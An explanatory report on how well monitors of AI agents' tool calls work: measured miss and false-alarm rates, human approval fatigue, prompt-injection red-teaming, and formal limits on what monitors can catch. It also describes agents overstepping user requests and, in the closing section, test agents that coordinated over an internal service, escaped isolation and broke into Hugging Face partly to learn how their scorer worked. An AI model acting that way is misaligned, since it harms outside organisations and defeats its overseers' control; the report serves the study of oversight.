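A tool-call monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous calls it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless calls it blocks. According to *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors built on language models, an effective monitor keeps both low. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because one that blocks every call has a miss rate of zero but also blocks every harmless call.

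### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Anthropic measured the false-alarm and miss rates of auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a quick check by a second model comes before a slower check. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 generated attempts to send data to an outsider.

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
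|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on generated data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check examines only the calls that the quick check would block, so it can only reduce false alarms and add misses. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the quick check would block 850, and the slower check releases 810 of them. Out of 1,000 data thefts, the quick check would block 982, and the slower check releases 39 of them. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a programmer interrupted on about one in twelve harmless calls would soon switch the monitor off.

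The 17% is the most relevant of these figures because it comes from real actions, but it's also the least certain. It represents 9 misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. It may also understate the true miss rate, because Anthropic drew each case from a session in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The set therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

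In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the history of a shared branch, which the request didn't cover. The shop's assistant could similarly treat "close this complaint" as permission to issue a refund. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

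### Two tests by outside researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. Their 128 prompts for work on servers and software releases led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. But even among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

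Ji and colleagues designed every prompt to be ambiguous, so, as they point out, this result doesn't contradict the 17%. It shows how much a miss rate depends on how people phrase their requests. "Answer the unread mail" sets no limits either, so the shop would be unwise to plan around 17%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since this test.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared six existing approval systems by the harm that got past them. One of their benchmarks, SABER, has 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach causes damage, such as leaking a password. With no approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With the five systems that judge a command from its text, between 14.8% and 18.8% did. The best of these five, auto mode, prevented only about a quarter of the harmful outcomes.

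The 14.8% isn't a fair score for Anthropic's product, though, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They also ran auto mode inside Claude Code and the unprotected agent outside it, so the monitor may not account for the whole difference between the two.

Their other benchmark shows that this kind of monitor is limited by the information it has. A command that cleans up a project can delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on the script it runs. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when no approval was required. When they had a model judge each command using the full conversation, it stopped more of the harm but also blocked 61.8% of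 the harmless tasks, because it had no information that could distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. A model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or restore the copy. Only 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. The researchers designed both the system and this benchmark and ran each task once, so an independent test might be less favourable. The method also suits file changes much better than `send_mail`, because nobody can undo a sent email.

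### How well do people do?

The usual alternative to a monitor is a person who approves each call. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If nearly every call is harmless, even an attentive reviewer will approve nearly every call, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than tool calls. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

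Anthropic therefore planted dangerous commands in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

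The counts that Anthropic published also show how far the two overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode allowed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of them. If these testers had reviewed every command auto mode allowed, the combined share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

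There were enough testers that the confidence interval around 13.6% runs only from about 12% to 16%. The setting is a bigger problem than chance. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have clicked faster than an owner would. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The planted commands were probably also easier for the classifier to catch, because they were unrelated to the user's request, whereas an overeager action grows out of it. That may be why auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands but 17% of the real overeager actions.

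Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells a product that people use more when it interrupts them less, and it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

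An independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found a much smaller gap between people and a model. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants reviewed each action themselves, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance for which actions the agent could always take, could never take or had to ask about.

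According to Yan's counts, people who approved each action stopped about 60% of the seven dangerous calls, the automatic reviewer stopped about 54%, and people who wrote their own rules stopped about 40%. The rules did worst because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the agent's requests.

The design of the study probably explains much of the difference between 60% and 13.6%. Participants answered at most 18 prompts, rather than dozens or hundreds. More than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, and reviewers stay alert when they often find something to refuse. Approval is also a less certain sign of error here, because participants may have welcomed an action they hadn't requested.

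### Approval fatigue

The decline over a session in Anthropic's study is an example of *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Developers reported similar behavior in the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), where 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, developers of systems whose failure could injure people or disrupt operations approved actions without close review more often than other developers did.

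Many users stop answering permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user had little information to judge it by. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Even a monitor that misses 17% of dangerous calls would give those users a check they otherwise lack.

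*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a monitor that refers more calls to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose a cautious monitor refers so many calls that the dangerous ones reach a person after the fiftieth prompt, when the person refuses 5% of them. A more selective monitor refers only a few calls, and the person refuses 17% of the dangerous ones. The cautious monitor would have to find more than three times as many dangerous calls to stop the same number.

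### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

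This is weaker evidence than the planted commands because users chose their own mode. Those who choose auto mode may be more experienced or do different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If 100,000 sessions in each mode produced 1,000 flags under manual approval and 3,000 under auto mode, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Anthropic gives no totals that would rule this out, although the gap persisted at every severity level it tested.

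### Do two monitors stop more than one?

Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous calls will together miss 1% only if their errors are independent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested monitors on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should block. The monitors were a set of 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges.

| Monitors | Miss rate of each | Expected if independent | Measured together |
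|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Rules and a model miss different actions, so combining them worked about as well as multiplying their miss rates predicts. Two models had much more overlap in what they missed, and each missed nearly half of the actions that the other missed. Yang's data can't show whether the models share a weakness or whether some actions are hard for any monitor to catch.

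The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a separate collection of 189 actions from areas they hadn't been written for, such as cloud accounts and database administration, even though no attacker was involved. The shop would face the same problem if it added a courier's booking system and kept its old rules.

The counts also depend on what happens when a monitor refers a call to a person. One model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether those actions were counted as stopped or missed. Given how people performed in Anthropic's study, a developer who counts every referral as a stopped call is probably too optimistic.

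Models from the same company seem to make the most similar errors. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had 16 models grade 2,904 records of programming sessions for severity after the fact. Errors were strongly correlated among Claude models and among GPT models, and averaging scores from different companies' models worked better than asking one model several times.

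In one session, an agent assigned to fix a bug also ran a live data process and made changes that were hard to reverse. The session's reference grade was 8 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, two newer Claude models gave it a 5, and two GPT models gave it a 7. A company that reviewed every session graded 7 or higher would have missed this one if it had used any of those Claude models as its monitor. The reference grades also came from models, and the researchers inserted the failures themselves, so the study is more useful for comparing monitors than for estimating how many real failures they catch.

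### What happens under attack?

Anthropic gave Apollo Research two weeks to attack auto mode. Apollo's staff inserted harmful actions into records of real programming sessions and shared with Anthropic some of those that the classifier missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks that it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

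Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to make the improvements, so the rate on new attacks may be slightly higher. If the old version also missed 12% of the new attacks, the new version would miss about 7.8% of them. Anthropic doesn't say how the changes affected false alarms. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons of the same project but gives no rates. Apollo is also developing its own monitor, Watcher, so it has a stake in this market.

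Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an attacker planted text to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money to a fraudster. It compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and ran each scenario ten times per configuration, making 720 attempts in each.

| Models | Mode | Attack success rate |
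|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

With permission checks off, only about one attack in a thousand succeeded against the Claude models. That left the monitor almost nothing to stop, so we can learn very little about auto mode from the Claude rows. The GPT rows are more informative about monitors, since Auto-review mode cut successful attacks by about 69%.

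That effect is smaller than OpenAI's own tests suggest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Auto-review refused 99.3% of generated injection cases in three categories and 90.3% of generated overeager actions. Auto-review examines only actions that would leave Codex's restricted environment, so some of the harmful calls in the Trajectory Labs test may never have reached it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

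Even with zero successes, the true success rate could be above zero, as with the 129 browser scenarios that Opus 5 withstood. If the 720 attempts on a model were independent, the rate could be as high as 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. If all ten runs of each scenario ended the same way, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the rate could be as high as 4.1%. The right limit is somewhere between the two and applies only to scenarios like these.

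The attacks were also easier to resist than ones designed for the models in the table, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. Optimising an attack means finding a model's weak points by trying many versions and keeping those that work. Newer models may not share those weak points and may have others that nobody looked for. The comparison is fairer because no model in it faced attacks tuned to it, but a criminal can subscribe to the product the victim uses and tune an attack on it. Attackers who adapt to the system they are attacking generally succeed much more often than the attacks in fixed test sets.

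### What an alarm is worth

As with the scanners for malicious tools, most alarms can be false if dangerous calls are rare, even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an agent makes a million calls and 100 of them are dangerous. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how common dangerous calls are, so the 100 is only an assumption. With Anthropic's rates from March:

- Dangerous calls caught: 100 × 83% = 83
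- Dangerous calls missed: 100 × 17% = 17
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.4% ≈ 4,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 83 ÷ (83 + 4,000) ≈ 2%

The 17% miss rate is uncertain, but with a miss rate of 9% or 30%, the share of alarms that are real would still be about 2%. The false-alarm rate matters far more. The quick check alone would catch about 93 of the 100 dangerous calls but raise about 85,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 900 would be real. The number of dangerous calls matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million calls were dangerous instead of 100, about 68% of the full system's alarms would be real. This is one reason a monitor can do very well in a test where half the calls are attacks but raise mostly false alarms in real use.

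If the shop's assistant made 1,000 calls a day, the monitor would raise four false alarms a day, stop a dangerous call about every 12 days and miss one about every two months. The real numbers would differ because Anthropic measured the rates on programming, not customer service.

Four false alarms a day are tolerable if the monitor just blocks the call, since Anthropic says that a false alarm usually leads to one retry. They are harder to tolerate if a staff member has to decide each time, because there would be about 49 false alarms for every real one. A staff member who became as inattentive as the testers did after 50 prompts would refuse about four of the 83 dangerous calls that the monitor had caught and approve the rest. The shop would be safer if calls stayed blocked unless someone actively overturned the block.

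## Which harms can monitoring of actions not catch, even in principle?

Better models and fuller records could lower many of the miss rates researchers have measured. Monitoring would still miss some harms, because the record of a harmful run can be identical to the record of a harmless one, and even a perfect judge of that record couldn't tell the two apart. Computer scientists worked out part of this limit long before language models could use tools.

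### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied every mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors belong to this class, and so do most blocking monitors for agents. Such a monitor has a record of what has happened in this run. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

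- Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*, a term from the 1970s that has nothing to do with AI safety. If P is the set of permitted runs and σ is a run outside it, there must be a step i such that

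σ[1..i] τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

In other words, the first i steps already make the run unacceptable, whatever follows.

"Never send mail after looking up an order" is a rule of this kind. A monitor needs only two states to enforce it, and it starts in the one on the left:

```
                      query_orders
  NO ORDER READ   -------------------->   ORDER READ
  other calls: allow                      send_mail: block

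other calls: allow
```

This monitor would have stopped the theft of order 4416 at the `send_mail` call. It would also block the reply about order 4417, because the assistant has to look up the order before it can tell the customer where the parcel is. The assistant could still answer a question about opening hours, but only before its first lookup. The monitor can fully enforce this rule, but no shop would want it because it blocks replies to routine questions about orders.

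Other sensible rules, such as "every complaint eventually gets a reply", don't meet the conditions. The assistant never definitely breaks this rule, because the reply could still come. If the rule sets a deadline of 24 hours, the monitor can raise an alert when the deadline passes, but it can't prevent the violation. As Schneider points out for a similar rule, a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time.

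A monitor that can delay actions can enforce somewhat more. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". This monitor could hold each payment until the confirmation arrives, then release both. A monitor that must allow or refuse each payment immediately can't enforce this rule without blocking legitimate payments.

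Ray also adapts Schneider's result to agents whose calls can't be undone. A monitor can enforce a safety property exactly if it can store enough of the history to apply the rule and if the facts it relies on are correct. "Never email personal data to an unapproved address" is a safety property, but somebody or something has to judge whether a message contains personal data, and the guarantee doesn't hold if that judgement is wrong.

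Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't remove this limit. Together they enforce all their rules, but each rule still concerns a single run. A tool that examines a program before it runs, such as the checker for CaMeL's plans, is outside Schneider's class because it can analyze runs that haven't happened. Schneider left open how much more such tools can enforce.

### When the reply must not depend on a secret

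Suppose the shop's order records include staff notes. The assistant may read the notes, but customers must not learn what is in them. A customer asks how long a refund takes.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's question | "How long will my refund take?" | "How long will my refund take?" |
| Staff note | "Suspected of fraud" | None |
| Assistant's reply | "Up to 14 days" | "Up to 5 days" |

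Either reply could be proper. But if the assistant wrote "14 days" because of the note, it disclosed something about the note, and a customer who knows that other people wait five days could guess what. To establish that the note caused the reply, an investigator has to know what the assistant would have written without it, and no log contains that if only run A happened.

Schneider noted in 2000 that rules about the flow of information are rules about sets of runs rather than individual runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term *hyperproperty* for such a rule. The classic example is *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe.

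Strict noninterference would prevent the assistant from telling customers anything about their own orders. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, therefore use a weaker rule for agents. For any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

low(t) is the task and any other input that isn't secret, and hi(t) is the sensitive material the agent can read. D selects the part of that material the task entitles the agent to use. obs(t) is the agent's disclosure, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the rule. In the shop, D would keep the order's status and drop the staff note. Runs A and B would then match on everything that comes before the word "then" in the rule, but their replies differ, so together they break the rule.

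When a run is compared with itself, both sides of each equation are the same, so every run complies when taken alone. A monitor that judges one run at a time and never blocks a compliant run therefore can't block anything, and it catches no violations of this rule. This holds however the monitor decides, so a more capable model wouldn't help.

Pandey and colleagues rule out catching such violations only for monitors that never block a compliant run. Real monitors do block harmless calls, and one that blocked every reply after the assistant had read a staff note would catch run A, but it would also block compliant runs.

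Agents add a further difficulty because their output varies. An assistant that ignored the notes might still write "14 days" by chance, so a single reply can't show whether the note mattered. Comparing runs gives only statistical evidence. If the assistant wrote "14 days" in 30% of runs with a note and 10% of runs without one, a tester would need about 62 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

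Pandey and colleagues also tested language models as judges. They used a solver to generate a pair of runs that broke the rule. Nine models approved almost every action when they examined the actions one at a time, but flagged the problem when they received both runs. None of the six existing guardrail systems the researchers surveyed compares runs in this way.

Clarkson and Schneider compare two runs by treating two copies of a system, run side by side, as one larger system. A rule whose violation shows only when two runs are compared then becomes an ordinary safety property of the pair. The shop could repeat a task with the staff note removed, using simulated tools so that no customer receives two emails. This test would cover only the notes and questions the tester had thought of. *PACE* (2026), which presents a system for checking calls at the boundary between an agent and its tools,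 uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim to achieve it. A defender at that boundary can't list every context the agent might meet.

### Data that leaves in other words

Taint tracking follows data through a single run, so it doesn't need to compare runs. This works well in conventional software, where a program moves a value by copying it and the tracker can copy the value's label at the same time. But a language model computes each word of its reply from everything in its context, so there is no separate step in which it copies an order record into an email.

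Suppose a customer has bought a cot and a pram. Her flatmate writes to the shop about a different parcel, and the assistant's reply includes congratulations on the baby. The reply reveals the purchase without repeating any words from the record. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) lists paraphrases, summaries and translations among the reasons conventional taint tracking doesn't transfer directly to agents. Untrusted text can also influence which tool the model calls next, even if none of the text appears in the call's arguments.

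In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested a monitor that combined taint tracking with fixed policies. It intercepted every tool call, followed sensitive data from one step to the next, and blocked calls that would send the data somewhere untrusted. The attacks in the test used unauthorised tools, moved sensitive data to places where it wasn't allowed, or combined skills that were harmless on their own.

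| Measure | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reached their final target | 100% | 23.0% |
| Unauthorised operations blocked | None | 87.0% |
| Accuracy in tracking sensitive data between steps | Not applicable | 66.67% |

The monitor stopped most of the attacks but tracked the data correctly only two thirds of the time. Badhe and Tiwari explain that the monitor attached its labels to exact strings, so the labels disappeared when the model reworded the data.

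The paper doesn't report how many attacks were run, so nobody can calculate how uncertain these percentages are. A score of 66.67% could come from two successes in three tests or from 200 in 300. The paper also doesn't report how many successful attacks depended on paraphrasing. The result shows the weakness exists, but it's a poor basis for estimating how often it would matter in the shop.

Better engineering can close this particular gap. FIDES's labels restrict a paraphrase as much as a copy, but they restrict many harmless replies just as much. Costa and colleagues describe a less restrictive approach by other researchers, who identify the messages that influenced a reply and regenerate the reply from those messages alone. The new reply was about as useful as the original and could carry a more permissive label.

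The tracker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) treats every message as if it may contain information from any record the agent has encountered. Before a message goes to an unfamiliar recipient, a checker compares it with those records and looks for paraphrases and indirect references. The checker can release a harmless message that strict labels would block, but it can make mistakes because it has to interpret the text.

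### Harmless calls that add up

Suppose the shop lets its assistant issue refunds of up to €50 without approval. A monitor that checks each refund separately would allow forty refunds of €30, because each is within the limit. Together they come to €1,200, which the shop may not have intended the assistant to spend.

A monitor with a memory can stop this. Ray describes a rule that keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a payment of v only if

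spent + v ≤ c,

where c is the daily cap. The shop could apply the same rule to all refunds together. With a cap of €200, the monitor would allow six refunds of €30 and block the seventh.

Pandey and colleagues tested a live agent running on a model with publicly available weights. In 22 of 60 runs (37%), each action was permitted, but together the actions exceeded what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that considered the actions together eliminated the failures in this test.

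*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the more precise rules about history depend on details in the trace, some of which an attacker can write. For example, if the shop allowed mail to any address that had appeared in an earlier email, the attacker's own email would add `stranger@example.org` to the allowed addresses.

Calls in separate sessions can also combine to cause harm. Clarkson and Schneider describe a secret split into several shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. A system could release one share in each run until it had released them all. A monitor that keeps records from earlier sessions can detect this because, unlike the refund example with the staff note, it involves only runs that actually happened.

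Longer records help only if the monitor can connect the relevant events. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes work by Stein and colleagues, who examined 10 to 600 runs together to find abuse spread across them. It also cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which agents spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors with more of the raw history could still miss the task, while one that tracked links between the changes did much better. If an attacker writes to the shop from ten unrelated addresses, the shop may have nothing that links the sessions.

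### The same call with a different effect

A model chooses a call after reading a tool's description, but the tool may run later. If the call has to wait for someone's approval, an administrator may install another version of the tool in the meantime. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) found calls that two versions of a tool both accepted but carried out differently.

| Tool and call | Version for which the model wrote the call | Version that ran it |
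|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server: create a repository, with no privacy setting | 1.4 makes it private | 1.3 makes it public |
| Azure's MCP server: create a resource, with no network setting | Beta 32 disables public access | Beta 31 enables it |
| DBHub, a database tool: change data in read-only mode | 0.22.6 refuses | 0.22.2 changes the data |

In all three cases the older version is the dangerous one, so the likely causes are a rollback or a system that runs both versions at once. Comparing tool descriptions wouldn't have revealed the DBHub problem, because the relevant parts of the descriptions were identical.

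Kim and Kang also tested the complete route with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model wrote calls with no recipient, which the tool's version at the time would have sent to a safe default. The researchers changed the default while the calls waited for permission, and all 12 waiting calls went to the new destination. A monitor that had examined the calls beforehand would have approved the same text that later ran.

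Their remedy is to bind each call to the version for which the model wrote it. The software may use a newer or older version only if an analysis of that version's code, done before the model wrote the call, shows that this particular call would stay within the approved effects. They compared this with simpler policies on six waiting calls, three of which had changed meaning:

| Policy | Safe calls completed | Changed calls that ran |
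|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Approve the whole replacement version | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analyse each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Six calls are enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to estimate its error rate. The method also needs reviewed descriptions of how each tool's code behaves. Four such descriptions covered 29 of 32 official releases without changes, and a person had to look at the other three. In the GitHub case, explicitly asking for a private repository is a simpler precaution, since a call that did so got one from either version.

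The shop can use these methods for tools it runs itself, but not for a supplier's remote tool whose code changes without notice.

### When the record doesn't settle consent

A staff member tells the assistant to "close this complaint", and it offers the customer a refund. Some staff members would approve of this and others would object. If the request, the order and the earlier messages are the same either way, the monitor cannot tell whether this staff member would approve.

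Suppose the monitor blocks such refunds with probability q. It then wrongly blocks a share q of the refunds that staff wanted and misses a share 1 − q of those they didn't want:

false-alarm rate + miss rate = q + (1 − q) = 1.

Blocking more calls reduces misses but increases false alarms. Ray proves that for any given information and miss rate, no rule or combination of models can push the false-alarm rate below a certain minimum. More information may lower that minimum. The result covers a single decision and assumes that blocking a call doesn't change the information available, so it doesn't directly describe an agent that tries something else after a refusal.

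Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode involved doubts about whether the user had consented, including cases where the user had approved a similar action earlier. In some cases, the record may have held enough information for a better judge to decide correctly. In others, the user may never have considered the question, in which case no log could contain the answer. The shop has to ask, or write down a refund limit beforehand.

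Delegation can also hide whether the user consented. When one agent assigns part of a task to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be. A monitor that examined only the second agent would treat everything in that instruction as the user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the assignment when the first agent makes it, while the monitor still has the user's own words.

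### Effects outside the monitored system

The two-state rule fails if the assistant can send data any way other than through `send_mail`. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deeply buried, and that the rule has to cover them all. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot used such a route.

General-purpose tools make monitoring rules harder to write. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a copy of a confidential file. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, a developer can write the rule in terms of those tools. If it has one tool that runs any command, the monitor receives a line of text for each action and can only approximate the rule. Replacing the general tool with narrower ones would make the rule precise again, but the agent could then do less.

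Other effects happen outside the systems the shop controls. The mail provider's tool could add a hidden recipient, as the fake Postmark package did, and a courier could misuse an address that the assistant was allowed to send. The shop can close its own unmonitored routes and check the mail service's log, but it can't observe what a recipient does with a message.

These limits therefore call for different responses:

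| Harm | Basis of the limit | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A reply depends on a secret | Proved, for a monitor that judges one run and blocks no compliant run | Comparing runs, or withholding the secret |
| A required action never happens | Proved, for a monitor that can only allow or refuse calls | Holding related actions together, or an alert after a deadline |
| Data leaves in other words | Engineering, although stricter labels cause more false alarms | Labels that cover the whole context |
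| Harmless calls add up | Engineering if the monitor can link the calls, missing information if it can't | Running totals and records across sessions |
| A call changes meaning | Engineering for the shop's own tools, missing information for a supplier's unannounced changes | Explicit arguments and calls bound to a version |
| Consent is unclear | Missing information | Asking the user, or written limits |
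| An effect happens elsewhere | Engineering within the shop's systems, missing information beyond them | Closing other routes and checking the recipient service's log |

### Preventing harm without recognising it

The shop can prevent a harmful run without recognising it as harmful. Schneider observes that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule in place of one it can't enforce directly. For example, if the assistant sends no mail after reading a secret, its mail can't reveal that secret. He adds that all monitors said to prevent information flow work this way, and that the stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs or, in the extreme case, everything.

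Isolation can take less work. If `query_orders` leaves out the staff notes, the assistant has the same information in runs A and B, so the note can't influence its reply and nobody has to compare the runs or judge the wording. But the assistant also loses any legitimate use of the notes, such as passing a suspicious refund to the fraud team.

The shop could recover that use with an established technique that Pandey and colleagues cite, in which a system runs a separate copy for each level of secrecy. One copy of the assistant would write to customers without access to the notes, and a second would read the notes and write only to staff. The proof about monitors still holds, because this technique controls what each copy can read instead of judging a finished reply. The shop would pay for more model calls, and the two copies would have to stay separate. If a staff member pasted the second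 copy's advice into the first copy's conversation, the notes could again influence the reply to the customer.

Removing a capability can prevent a harmful action even when the monitor doesn't know what the user wanted. If the assistant can only draft messages, it can't issue a refund after misreading "close this complaint". But a staff member then has to send every reply and approve every refund, including the routine ones that the shop bought the assistant to handle.

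## What did monitoring catch and miss in the incidents of 2026?

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if somebody reads it, decides what to do and acts in time. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into other organisations' systems without permission. The published accounts describe two kinds of failure. In some cases, nobody noticed what the agent was doing. In others, staff noticed but let it continue, or waited weeks before telling the affected organisation.

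### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. But they could download software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and they used this service to exchange messages and eventually to reach the internet.

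METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The sequence of warnings comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

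| Date | Signal | Who read it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | None reported |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders, who traced it to ExploitGym | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory had stopped working | Responders, who found that someone had gained administrator access | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
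| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Asked the next day about effects on its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs later that day |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI's responders, who compared findings with Hugging Face | Concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the break-in |

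The response to the 27 June alert was the clearest failure to act. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and fourteen days later agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but they may have thought that an agent scanning a network during a hacking test was just doing the test.

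Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, since the attack came from agents that OpenAI launched later and relied on a different flaw in Artifactory. But it would have given OpenAI a reason to look into the message board before launching those agents.

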